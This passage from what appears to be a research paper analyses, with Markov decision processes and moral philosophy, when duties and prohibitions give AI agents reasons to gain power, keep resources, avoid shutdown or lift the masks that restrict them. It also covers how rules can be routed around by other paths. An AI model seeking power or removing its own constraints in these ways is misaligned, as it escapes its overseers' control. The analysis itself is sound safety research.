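The procedure requires a complete map of the transitions and prohibitions. Papadopoulos and Vouros's agent has only examples of safe behavior, so they use an approximation that it can learn. Their method lowers an action's value for each later state that looks unsafe and counts ordinary rewards only in states that look safe. An action can therefore score well because it leads back to safety, so the agent learns to recover from doubtful states as well as to avoid them.

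### Obeying now and obeying always

A prohibition such as "never fly over the school" has two readings. On the present reading, which philosophers call time-relative, the agent complies as long as the rule permits what it does now. On the whole-future reading, it must also choose now so that it will never violate the rule later. If *a*_t is the action the agent takes at time *t*, and C(*s*_t) the set of permitted actions in its state at that time, the two requirements are:

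- Present reading: *a*_t is in C(*s*_t).
- Whole-future reading: P(*a*_k is in C(*s*_k) for every *k* ≥ *t*) = 1.

On the present reading, the drone may fly from Field to Valley and on to Ridge, because the rule permits each flight when the drone makes it. The drone may also recharge, but only its goal could give it a reason to. The whole-future reading rules out the flight to Valley, and so gives the drone a reason to prepare whatever its goal.

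An ordinary action mask implements the present reading. If the drone reaches Edge, the mask removes every action, and the definition of an optimal policy no longer applies. Moral philosophers call this a prohibition dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines as a situation in which every feasible action is forbidden. Its example is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to decide which of her two children will be killed, and both will die if she refuses. Unlike Sophie, whose dilemma was created by the guard, the drone reaches Edge through its own earlier choice.

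The whole-future reading doesn't allow a violation now to prevent more violations later, because the future it covers begins with the present act. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues does make this trade while learning, trying risky actions early because finding out sooner which ones are safe prevents violations in later episodes. They prove that when costs have a simple linear form, its total violation grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes would raise the bound only about tenfold. An agent that accepts early violations for this reason treats compliance as a goal to promote over time.

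### How large a reserve a duty demands

Certainty is often unattainable, so a whole-future duty might instead limit the chance of ever violating. Suppose an agent has to get through ten periods, and in each of them a shock arrives with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A shock could be a breakdown or an unexpected bill. Each one uses up a unit of the agent's reserve, and if the reserve is empty, the agent has to breach a constraint. An agent that starts with *r* units breaches if there are more than *r* shocks, which has probability

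1 − Σ (10 choose *i*) · 0.1^*i* · 0.9^(10 − *i*), summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *r*.

| Units of reserve | Chance of a breach | Reduction due to the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | – |
| 1 | 26% | 39 points |
| 2 | 7% | 19 points |
| 3 | 1.3% | 5.7 points |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.1 points |

The agent needs three units in reserve to keep its risk at or below 5 percent, and four if the limit is 1 percent. This calculation doesn't use the reward function, so the agent needs its reserve for every goal, not just most, including Bales and colleagues' goal of doing nothing.

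The need is also limited. With a 5 percent limit on the chance of a breach, a fourth unit is useful to the agent only if it serves the agent's goal. If the agent instead had to make a breach as unlikely as possible, every unit up to the tenth would help. The agent also needs ten units to be certain of complying, because with *k* periods left, it is in the compliance-safe set only if it has at least *k* units.

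Longer duties require a larger reserve. The 5 percent limit takes four units over 20 periods and 15 over 100. If the periods never end, the shocks will exhaust any finite reserve, so the agent needs a continuing source of new units. The agent could also reduce the number of shocks. Halving their probability to 0.05 lowers the required reserve over ten periods from three units to two at the 5 percent limit, and from four to three at the 1 percent limit. An agent with more control over its surroundings can therefore comply with a smaller reserve, but that control is also a form of power.

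All these figures apply only if the agent can't avoid the shocks. If it could shut down before the first period, and being off breached no constraint, it would meet any limit without a reserve.

### When refusal is always available

The incentive to prepare disappears if every duty is a prohibition and the agent can always refuse to act without violating a duty. C(*s*) then contains at least the refusal in every state, so there are no dead ends, the first pass of the procedure deletes nothing, and every state is in the compliance-safe set. The whole-future reading requires no more than the present reading, because no permitted act can leave the agent unable to comply later. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the hard constraints on the company's AI model Claude restrict only Claude's own actions, so refusal is always compatible with all of them, though it may conflict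 with Claude's other values.

Such an agent can still have reason to gain power because of its goal. In the running example, which has no dead ends, Expand is the better choice for most goals.

An agent can also give up the option of harmless refusal by starting something. At Hangar, the drone can refuse any flight by staying where it is, but once it has taken off, it can't simply stop. Similarly, a surgeon can decline to begin an operation but can't walk out halfway through.

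The drone can therefore be sure of complying either by staying in the hangar or by taking off and relying on the charger. If there were no charger, the procedure would go on to delete Field, and the drone would have to stay at Hangar forever. A drone that cares only about being at Hangar would lose nothing, but with most other goals it would be better off if someone built a charger. The constraint alone doesn't require the drone to seek one, because staying put is permitted. But if the drone's goal takes it out of the hangar, the constraint gives it a reason to acquire a way to fly without risking a violation.

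### Promises, protection and repayment

Positive duties require the agent to do something, so refusing can violate them. In a Markov decision process, a duty to take action *a* in state *s* leaves *a* as the only member of C(*s*). If two duties require different actions in the same state, no action satisfies both and the state is a dead end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student felt obliged to fight the Germans, but also to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation. Philosophers call this an obligation dilemma, because more than one action is obligatory and the agent can't do them all.

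Even a single positive duty can require the agent to gather resources. Suppose an agent owes three units, which fall due after five steps, and it can earn one unit per step with certainty. With *m* units in hand and *k* steps left, it can be sure of repaying exactly when

*m* + *k* ≥ 3.

If the agent starts with nothing, it has to earn in three of its five steps, whatever its goal, and can use the other two as it likes. If each attempt to earn has a 90 percent chance of success, the agent can't be certain of repaying. Trying at every step until it has enough keeps the risk of default to 0.9 percent, but idling for the first step would raise it to 5.2 percent.

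Shutting down keeps an agent from killing anyone, but it also guarantees a default if the agent has not yet earned and repaid the money it owes. Once the agent has repaid the debt, the duty to repay gives it no further reason to stay on.

In the running example, we can represent a promise to keep working by making the end state beyond Stop a dead end. Modest is then best for 2/8 of goals and Expand for 6/8. If modest means are also not enough to keep the promise, the end states beyond Modest are dead ends too. Expand is then the only action that leaves the agent able to keep the promise, whatever its goal.

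A duty to protect people can require more power than a duty to repay a debt, because a debt has a fixed size, while there may be no fixed limit on how many people need protecting or from what. A lifeguard who has a duty to save swimmers in distress must be at the beach and fit to swim. If her duty covered every beach in the country, she would need a large organization.

A duty that gives way to a stronger one may still give an agent a reason to survive and keep resources. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that one shouldn't return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the borrower can return it later, when the owner is no longer a threat. To do that, the borrower has to keep the weapon and still be around. W. D. Ross held that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make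 it up to the person she let down, which may also take resources.

Positive duties can also set agents against each other. *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell, 1988) describes two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll for her birthday. The only shop in town that sells the dolls has one left. McConnell uses the case against a form of utilitarianism on which each parent ought to buy the doll, though they can't both do so. The same conflict arises if each parent has a duty to keep the promise, and each then has a reason to reach the shop first. Each therefore needs more power than the other, but only as a means of keeping the promise.

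Conflicts of this kind need not arise when duties require very little. McConnell imagines a moral theory that requires only that everyone remain silent and celibate, and suggests that it might avoid conflicts between people even if they interacted. One person's silence doesn't prevent anyone else's, so nobody has to compete for the chance to comply.

An agent with both positive duties and prohibitions may have a strong reason to gain power and no permitted way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Michael Walzer's example of a politician who has to make a deal with a dishonest ward boss to get elected and do good. Walzer thinks the politician should make the deal for the good of the community, although this breaks a general moral rule. An agent that never breaks its prohibitions would have to refuse the deal and look for votes elsewhere, and it would lose the election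 if the deal were the only way to win.

### Arranging one's life to avoid moral conflict

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that moral dilemmas are real. Greenspan (1983) illustrates the view with a doctor who ought to save each of two patients equally in need of his attention, but can't save both. Marcus held that rules can lead to such conflicts and still be consistent, as long as in some possible world people could obey all of them in all circumstances.

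This is a weak requirement, and McConnell doubts that it would comfort anyone facing a dilemma. His example is a criminal defense attorney who must keep her client's disclosures confidential but must tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could satisfy both duties in a world where clients never lie under oath, but that doesn't help her when a client has just lied. In terms of the model, rules pass Marcus's test if they create no dead ends in at least one possible process. But an agent that wants to comply needs its state to be in the compliance-safe set of its actual process.

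Marcus also thought that, because obligations can conflict, we should arrange our lives and institutions so that we face as few dilemmas as possible. This comes close to telling an agent to stay in the compliance-safe set, and it can support either more power or more restraint. The doctor could hire a colleague and buy more equipment so that he can treat two emergencies at once, or he could take on fewer patients. An agent whose goal is best served by many commitments will tend to prefer the extra capacity, while one that gains little from them can make fewer.

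The whole-future reading directly requires some of this restraint. It rules out any promise the agent might be unable to keep, because making one would take the agent out of the compliance-safe set.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who have already gone wrong in this way, for instance by knowingly making two conflicting promises, can still act rightly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Alan Donagan accepted that such a person may do wrong whatever she does next, but he saw no deep flaw in moral theory, since she created the problem by violating a moral norm. Other philosophers deny that even this kind of dilemma is possible. Thomas Hill, for example, thinks that morality requires people to act rightly in their current situation, however they got there. On Hill's view, an agent that has failed to prepare still has some right act available, which makes the failure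 less serious and weakens the case for building up reserves to avoid it.

### Whether a duty includes securing the means

Someone could accept these calculations and still deny that a duty to comply includes a duty to secure the means of complying. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that an agent has a duty to do something only if it is able to do it. If so, an agent that lacks the means to comply might not be breaching any duty when it fails to comply.

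Some duties clearly work this way because they are conditional. Vranas (2018), in *I Can Obey*, considers an obligation to vaccinate someone tomorrow if you synthesize a vaccine today. You violate it only if you synthesize the vaccine and then fail to vaccinate, so an agent with this duty has no reason to acquire a laboratory. If vaccinating people would get in the way of its goal, it even has a reason not to make the vaccine.

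But many duties are not conditional on having the means. A borrower who gambles away the money the day before repayment is due hasn't escaped the debt. The reply also has support from deontic logic, the logic of obligation. One of its standard principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers basic despite some debate, is

□(A → B) → (OA → OB),

where □ means "necessarily" and O means "the agent ought to". If the agent ought to do A, and can't do A without B, then it ought to bring about B. Nobody can repay a debt on Friday without having the money on Friday, so a duty to repay implies a duty to have the money.

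The principle covers only what is necessary. It doesn't require the borrower to earn the money if she could sell her car instead. It also doesn't require an agent to hold the reserve in the ten-period example, because an agent with no reserve has a 35 percent chance of meeting no shocks and so might comply without one. The requirement to hold three units comes from the 5 percent limit on risk, and an agent whose duty includes no such limit may not have to hold any.

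Whether a duty gives the agent a reason to gain power therefore depends on its exact terms, which the designers of an artificial agent can choose. They could make the agent's positive duties conditional on already having the means, or add exemptions for cases where it can't comply. But exemptions can create incentives of their own. Suppose the drone may cross the school if it has no alternative. Edge is then no longer a dead end, and the drone no longer has to recharge to be sure of complying. But if its goal lies on the far side of the school, it now has a reason to fly to Ridge repeatedly until the wind carries it to Edge, where the exemption lets it cross. Fitting a parachute, so that the drone can always come down harmlessly, would also remove the need to recharge, without ever allowing the drone to cross the school.

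## Prohibitions that depend on who acts and on what happened before

Whether an act is wrong often depends on who does it and what happened before, as well as on the act and the present state. A promise to water a neighbor's plants binds only the person who made it, and whether someone may spend money can depend on how they got it. There are several ways to write such rules into a decision process, and they differ in how much reason they give an agent to gain power. The figures in this section follow from the definitions, except where an author is named.

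### Three versions of one duty

Consider a duty not to commit some kind of violation, such as killing someone or breaking a promise. Let v_i(*t*) be the number of violations that person or machine *i* commits at step *t*, with the agent as number 1. The duty could take any of these forms:

- A cost on everyone's violations: the agent minimizes E[Σ_t Σ_i v_i(*t*)].
- A cost on the agent's own violations over time: the agent minimizes E[Σ_t v_1(*t*)].
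- A mask on the agent's present act: at each step *t*, the agent chooses only among actions with v_1(*t*) = 0.

The sums start from the present, and minimizing them takes priority over the agent's goal. Philosophers call the first form agent-neutral, because it gives everyone the same aim. The second is agent-relative, and the third is both agent-relative and time-relative. The first form fits a Markov decision process with a single agent if we treat other people as part of the environment, so that their violations are events the agent can make more or less likely.

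Two cases distinguish the three forms. In one, others will kill five people unless the agent kills one. In the other, a courier has promised one delivery today and five tomorrow but has fuel for only one day, so keeping today's promise means breaking all five of tomorrow's.

| Form of the duty | Kill one to stop others killing five? | Break one promise today to keep five tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
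| Cost on everyone's violations | Yes (1 against 5) | Yes (1 against 5) |
| Cost on the agent's own violations | No (1 against 0) | Yes (1 against 5) |
| Mask on the present act | No | No |

In this example, a cost on the courier's own violations differs from a mask only because the courier can't keep all its promises. The courier starts outside the compliance-safe set, since keeping today's promise leads to a dead end tomorrow. If every state has a permitted action, an agent can bring its own violations down to zero, but only by never taking a forbidden action, so the cost and the mask allow exactly the same policies.

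In Frances Kamm's well-known version of the courier's problem, someone has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and he can now stop it only by killing a bystander. Many people judge that he may not. This is puzzling if the point of the duty is to avoid killings of one's own, because he would end up with one instead of five. Philosophers call this the intrapersonal paradox of deontology. The idea that each person answers only for his own acts explains why A may not kill B to stop W, but not why the bomber may not kill the bystander, since every killing would be his own.

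In a decision process, whether the bomber should kill the bystander also depends on when his violations are counted. If they are counted when the victims die, a duty to minimize his own violations requires him to kill the bystander, since that leaves one death instead of five. If the violation is counted when he plants the bomb, it was already counted yesterday. Killing the bystander would then add one violation and refraining would add none, so the same duty requires him to refrain.

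### Policing others and managing oneself

Penalizing an agent for everyone's violations gives it a reason to gain power. Suppose that in the running example other people commit an average of 0.5 violations per step if the agent shuts down (Stop), 0.4 if it carries on with modest means (Modest), and none if it expands and polices them (Expand). Expand then minimizes violations whatever the agent's goal. Even a finite penalty could make Expand the best choice for every goal, compared with two-thirds of goals without the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 3 per violation, Stop yields at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per step and Modest at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while Expand yields at least 0. The agent would also commit violations to expand if it expected to prevent more than it committed.

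Penalizing an agent only for its own violations gives it no reason to police anyone else. If the duty is a pure prohibition, shutting down is a reliable way to comply. But the penalty also rewards control over the agent's own future. Suppose a machine has promised ten deliveries, each with a 20 percent chance of failing, so it expects to break two promises. If it breaks an eleventh promise, due today, and spends the time on repairs, each delivery's chance of failing drops to 5 percent. The expected total is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the machine breaks today's promise. Shutting down would be worse, because it would break all eleven.

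A mask on the present act requires the agent to keep the promise it is bound by now, and preventing violations by other people, or by itself later, does not count toward that duty. Seeking power may still serve the agent's goal, since the theorems apply to the restricted process. Removing the mask may also serve it. If some permitted action would lift the mask for all later steps, the agent could afterwards do everything it could do before and more. In the running example with Expand forbidden and uniform rewards, lifting the mask would raise POWER at the start from 0.75 to 0.9, and would be the better choice for two-thirds of goals.

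Both a penalty on the agent's own future violations and the whole-future reading count against lifting the mask, because lifting it would lead the agent to commit more violations. A designer who relies on a mask that covers only the present act also has to forbid the agent from lifting it.

### Turning duties into goals

Some philosophers argue that duties like these differ less from goals than they appear to. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have defended consequentializing, a procedure that starts from the acts a moral theory permits and ranks outcomes so that those acts always have the best ones. An outcome includes who did what, so A can rank a world where A kills B below one where W kills three people, while W may rank them differently. If the ranking can also change with time, the procedure covers the courier who keeps today's promise.

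Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the procedure fails for some theories. He defines a consequentialist theory as one that gives every agent the same ranking, never leaves an agent without a right act, and reaches verdicts in different choices that, roughly, a single ranking could produce.

Brown's requirement that all agents share one ranking matters little in a Markov decision process, where the reward function belongs to one agent and can refer to that agent's acts. His ban on dilemmas matters more. If a mask prohibits every action in some state, an agent bound by it has no permitted action there, while a maximizer in a finite process always has a best available action.

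Time-relativity causes a further difficulty. To follow a mask on the present act by maximizing, the agent at step *t* would have to maximize

E[Σ γ^(*k* − *t*) · r(*s*_k)] − λ · v_1(*t*), with the sum over *k* = *t*, *t* + 1, …

where λ is a large penalty. At step *t* this agent ignores its violations at *t* + 1, and one step later it treats them as decisive. A single reward function can't change in this way. The agent might plan today to steal tomorrow, then refuse to when tomorrow comes.

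In one sense, a reward function can still always reproduce the duty's verdicts. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every policy that doesn't randomize and depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. One such function gives 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. This would consequentialize the courier's conduct, but only by copying the verdicts into the reward, one state at a time. It also merges the duty with the agent's goal, so a courier with another goal would need another reward function.

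Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a more systematic account of when a reward function can represent what someone wants. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Suppose these preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Some utility function *u* then represents them, and we can define the reward for a step as the change it makes:

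r(step; history) = u(history followed by step) − u(history).

Since *u* may depend on the whole history, computing this reward may require complete memory of the past. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

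The theorem covers duties that depend on the past, since *u* can assign a low value to histories in which the agent spends stolen money. It doesn't cover absolute duties, because they violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers complying and getting a high reward to complying and getting a low one, and prefers either to violating the duty. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But an absolutist considers the mixture worse than the middle outcome if it includes any chance of a violation, and better if it includes none, so no mixture is exactly as good.

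Budgets for expected violation conflict with independence, which says that a preference between two options must stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. In the running example, suppose the budget is 0.05, Expand has a reward of 0.9 and an expected violation of 0.1, and Modest has a reward of 0.6 and no risk. The agent prefers Modest because Expand exceeds the budget. Now suppose the agent chooses between two fair coin flips. Both lead to Stop on tails, but on heads the first leads to Modest and the second to Expand. The second flip has an expected violation of exactly 0.05 and a higher expected reward, so the agent prefers it. Bowling and colleagues use a different example to show that constrained Markov decision processes can violate both independence and continuity.

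One can keep such duties by replacing the single number with several. According to Bowling and colleagues, Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions. For decision processes, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterized by a Markov reward with several dimensions. An agent with a duty and a goal could have one dimension for each.

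### What a Markov reward cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a single Markov reward. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, which a reward function expresses if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse. They prove that for some tasks of this kind, no Markov reward expresses the task. Their simplest example is a grid on which the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

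A smaller example shows why. An agent passes through two rooms, turning left or right in each, and must not turn the same way twice. If left-then-right and right-then-left are both optimal, then both turns are optimal in each room, so left-then-left is optimal too, although the rule forbids it. A mask on the original states is no better, because it has to permit both turns in each room and so permits every combination of them. Many duties likewise make what an agent may do now depend on what it did earlier, including duties to treat like cases alike and to finish what one has started.

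Suppose instead that the agent may turn right at most once. No Markov reward makes all three acceptable policies optimal and the fourth worse, but giving every right turn a slightly lower reward ranks the fourth policy last. An agent that maximizes this reward never turns right, even though the rule allows one right turn.

Abel and colleagues also describe a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can express this task, because the action never affects the reward the agent collects. Some people think that a good person must be disposed not to kill even in situations she will never face. A mask can include such a requirement, since a mask applies in every state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such requirements, because their account treats policies with the same possible histories as equally good.

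These failures also occur in tasks drawn at random. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 tasks at a time for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed by any reward function. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It compares the visit distributions of acceptable policies with those of policies that differ from them in one action.

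Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard: a reward function must rank all policies correctly, not just make the right ones optimal. They prefer it because a learning system in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. By this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only by adding them up with fixed weights. Except in degenerate cases, it can't give one objective strict priority over another or maximize one subject to a minimum on the other.

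The penalties discussed earlier can keep every optimal policy from violating a rule and still rank other policies differently than strict priority for the rule would. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 per violation is enough to keep optimal policies from violating the rule, provided there are no dead ends. But a policy that collects the maximum of 10 with a 1 percent chance of a single violation scores 9 under this penalty, which places it above a policy that never violates the rule and collects nothing. Strict priority for the rule would reverse that ranking.

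Skalse and Abate also identify modal tasks, in which success depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start state. For any particular environment, some reward function can express such a task, but no single function expresses it in all environments unless the task depends only trivially on the environment. A duty to stay in the compliance-safe set, taken as a requirement in its own right, is modal because whether the drone may take off depends on whether it could reach a charger. A designer would have to work out in advance which states are safe and write that into the reward.

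Limits on power are also modal, because power is what an agent could achieve. Turner proposes one such limit, attainable utility preservation, in his dissertation. It rewards an agent for its assigned task and penalizes it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks.

### Adding memory to the state

Duties about the past are easier to handle than modal ones. The only reason a Markov reward can't express the rule about the two rooms is that the agent's state in the second room doesn't record what it did in the first. If we split the second room into two states, one for each earlier turn, an ordinary mask can forbid repeating the turn. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and colleagues resolved cases of this kind in later work by adding states.

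A general way to add such records is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed list of memory states and a rule for moving between them. Reinforcement learning researchers use automata called reward machines for this purpose. As *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines it, a reward machine has

- a finite set *U* of memory states, with a starting state *u*₀
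- a function that gives the next memory state, based on the current one and on which of a list of propositions have just become true
- a function that gives the reward on the same basis.

A labeling function determines which propositions each step makes true. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a marketplace after completing its tasks in the right order receives a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. This reward depends on the past, but the automaton's state records which metal the agent collected.

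The combined process has states (*s*, *u*), where *s* is the original state and *u* the memory. Its transition probabilities are

P(*s′*, *u′* | *s*, *u*, *a*) = P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *u′* is the memory state that follows from this step, and 0 otherwise.

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action. To represent a prohibition, we let the set of permitted actions depend on the memory, so C(*s*) becomes C(*s*, *u*). We don't need the automaton's reward function for this.

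Finite memory limits which rules an automaton can enforce. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that standard reward machines can't handle tasks that require counting, and proposes a more expressive kind that can. A rule against spending more than one has honestly earned requires counting if earnings are unlimited. If the agent can never have more than *N* units left to spend, *N* + 1 memory states are enough.

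### Clean and tainted money

The rule "never use funds obtained by deceit" needs only two memory states. The agent starts clean, becomes tainted if it obtains money by deceit, and then stays tainted. Each original state therefore has a clean copy and a tainted copy.

Suppose the agent can raise money honestly or by deceit, and either way it reaches a junction with six end states, four that cost money and two that are free. An agent that raised the money honestly may go to any of the six, but one that used deceit may go only to the two free ones. If rewards are uniform, the junction's POWER is 6/7 for the honest agent and 2/3 for the deceitful one. Honesty keeps more options open, so the agent has a reason to be honest even though the rule doesn't forbid deceit.

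The strength of this reason depends on what the agent's goals can be about. If a goal can assign different rewards to the clean and tainted copies of a state, the agent has eight distinct end states. For an agent that maximizes average reward, with rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, honesty is best for 6/8 of goals and deceit for 2/8. Theorem 6.13 applies without modification, because the six clean outcomes contain a copy of the two tainted ones and share no states with them.

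Most of the goals we have in mind give the copies the same reward. An agent that wants to end up in a certain city gets the same reward for being there however it paid for the ticket. For such goals, the two end states open to a tainted agent are two of the six open to a clean one. In the long run, honesty is therefore strictly better for the two-thirds of goals whose best end state costs money, and it ties with deceit for the rest. If deceit is quicker, an agent that discounts the future may prefer it for some goals.

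The theorems need an adjustment to handle goals of this kind. Reassigning rewards among all the states of the combined process would soon give the clean and tainted copies of a state different rewards. To prevent that, we can add up the time a policy spends in all the copies of each original state:

f̄(*s*) = Σ_u f(*s*, *u*).

The policy's value is still f̄ · **r**, where **r** now lists one reward for each original state. The swap argument works as before, but only with relabelings of the original states. Adding memory can therefore change which options are available without changing which goals we count.

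Small changes in the rule can remove the incentive to be honest. If a tainted agent can become clean by returning the money and earning it again, it can eventually reach all six end states. Honesty and deceit then serve every goal equally well in the long run, and deceit only delays the agent. The memory may also record other people's deceit, so that money stays tainted when it changes hands. The duty is still agent-relative if it restricts only the agent's own spending, but the agent now has a reason to find out where its money comes from.

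A prohibition that depends on past actions can also make an agent wary of commitments. A lawyer who may never act against a former client has fewer cases open to her after each client she accepts. For most goals, she would do better to put off accepting a client who is of no use to her.

### Goals about whole histories

We could also let goals depend on the full history, so that an agent might care about the order in which it visits places. This affects the tendency to seek power much more than adding a mask does, and whether it strengthens or weakens that tendency depends on what the histories include.

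We can compare the possibilities by slightly changing the running example. After the junction, the agent takes three more steps, and at each one it can go to any of the end states in its region. It has six commands at every step. After Expand, each command leads to a different state. After Modest, three commands lead to each of the two states, and after Stop, all six lead to the same state. Only the last three steps count toward the agent's goal. The table gives the share of goals for which each first action is best, assuming the values that make up a goal are drawn independently from one continuous distribution.

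| What the goal assigns values to | Stop | Modest | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, added up over the steps | 1/9 | 2/9 | 6/9 |
| Each sequence of states | 1/225 | 8/225 | 216/225 |
| Each sequence of states and commands | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first row gives the familiar figures. If every sequence of states has its own value, there are 1, 8 and 216 sequences to choose from, and Expand is best for 96 percent of goals. The tendency to gain power is then much stronger than in the original theorems, and it grows with the number of steps.

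When goals can also depend on the commands, the tendency disappears. An agent that has shut down can still issue 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sequences of commands, as many as an agent that has expanded. Its commands no longer do anything, but a goal can still rank one sequence above another. Swapping the values of the sequences after Stop with those after Expand turns each goal that favors Stop into one that favors Expand, and vice versa, so neither has an advantage.

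Almost all of the goals in the last row are strange. They place as much value on useless commands as on anything that happens in the world, and nobody would design or train an agent to have one. But the result shows that the theorems assume goals concern the states an agent brings about, not what it does to bring them about. Duties do concern what the agent does, so consequentializing a duty means letting the agent's utility depend on its acts. If we then count every utility function of that kind, the tendency we set out to measure disappears.

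The same can happen by accident when a modeler adds memory. If an automaton stored every command, each history would have its own copy of each state, and if goals could assign a separate reward to every copy, the result would be the case in the last row of the table. We avoid this by using the memory to determine what the agent may do and making rewards depend only on the original states.

### Norms in temporal logic

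For complicated rules, designers can write a formula, commonly in linear temporal logic, and have a program construct the automaton. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines formulas in this logic as basic statements about single steps, combined using "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and four operators for time: next, always, eventually and until. The rule about deceit becomes "always, if the agent obtains money by deceit, then always not (the agent spends money)".

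Kasenberg and Scheutz built a system of this kind in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018) and tested it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. They write norms in linear temporal logic, give each one a weight, and combine the resulting automata with a Markov decision process. When the robot can't satisfy all of its norms, it looks for the policy with the smallest weighted total of violations. Because this total counts the robot's own violations over time, the robot could break a minor norm now to avoid breaking an important one later.

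*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) extends the approach to continuous measurements such as speed or distance. It uses formulas about how these measurements change over time as the propositions of a reward machine. The system has to store part of the history to evaluate the formulas. It learns a single value function over the combined state, whereas earlier methods typically learned one for each state of the machine.

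A formula can also serve as the agent's objective. In the version that Subramani and colleagues study, the agent maximizes the probability that the formula is true of its whole history. If the formula is "always keep every promise", the courier from the beginning of this section has no reason to prefer either choice, because the formula will be false whether it breaks one promise or five. More generally, after a first violation such an agent has no reason to avoid a second. A penalty for each violation would give it a reason, but would also bring back the reason to commit one violation to prevent several.

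Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and find none that is both highly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. Reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express a task that the other can't. Some of the more abstract methods can express everything the methods below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect none of these is tractable to optimize in general.

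## When a constraint removes the incentive and when it only changes the route

Rules, in whichever formalism they are written, can either block one route to power and leave the agent with as much reason as before to find another, or remove the advantage that power had for most goals. We can tell which has happened by comparing what each move leads to before and after the rules apply. The test and figures in this section follow from the definitions, except where the text names an author.

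### A test with four results

Take two moves from the same state, such as Expand and Modest. Without a constraint, the long-run outcomes beyond Expand contain a copy of those beyond Modest, with some to spare. The two moves also form a fork, since they share no outcomes with each other or with a third move. Now list the outcomes that the agent can still reach on each side through permitted actions. If the rules forbid one of the moves itself, use any permitted route that leads to the same region. The comparison can come out in four ways:

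| Outcomes still within reach | Effect on an agent that maximizes average reward |
|---|---|
| The same as before on both sides, by other routes | Only the channel changes |
| Fewer on the larger side, which still contains a copy of the smaller side and more | The incentive is weaker |
| Each side contains a copy of the other | There is no incentive either way |
| The formerly smaller side contains a copy of the other and more | The incentive points the other way |

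When a constraint changes only how the agent may reach an outcome, and at least one permitted route remains, as many goals favor each side as before, because the best long-run average for any goal depends only on which outcomes the agent can reach. The conclusion of Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues therefore still holds. Banning two of the exits beyond Expand weakened its advantage over Modest, banning four removed it, and banning five reversed it.

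The second result assumes that the smaller side loses nothing. If a mask removes two of the six exits beyond Expand and one of the two beyond Modest, Expand's advantage grows from 3:1 (six exits to two) to 4:1 (four exits to one), even though Expand lost more exits.

Each pair of moves needs its own comparison. When Expand and Modest are equally good, both can still be better than Stop, so an agent may have no reason to expand but still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

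### Detours and patience

A permitted route is often slower than the one it replaces. Suppose a rule forbids the direct move to Expand's junction, but the agent can get there by another route that takes ten extra steps. To isolate the effect of the delay, suppose also that only the end states carry reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An end state with reward *R* is worth γ²*R*/(1 − γ) by a direct route and γ^12 · *R*/(1 − γ) by the slow one. Expand is therefore the best choice when

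γ^10 · (best of six rewards) > best of three rewards,

where the three belong to the end states beyond Stop and Modest. The chance that all three fall below a number *x* is *x*³. Putting the left-hand side in place of *x* and averaging gives the share of goals that favor Expand:

γ^30 · E[(best of six)³] = γ^30 · 6/9.

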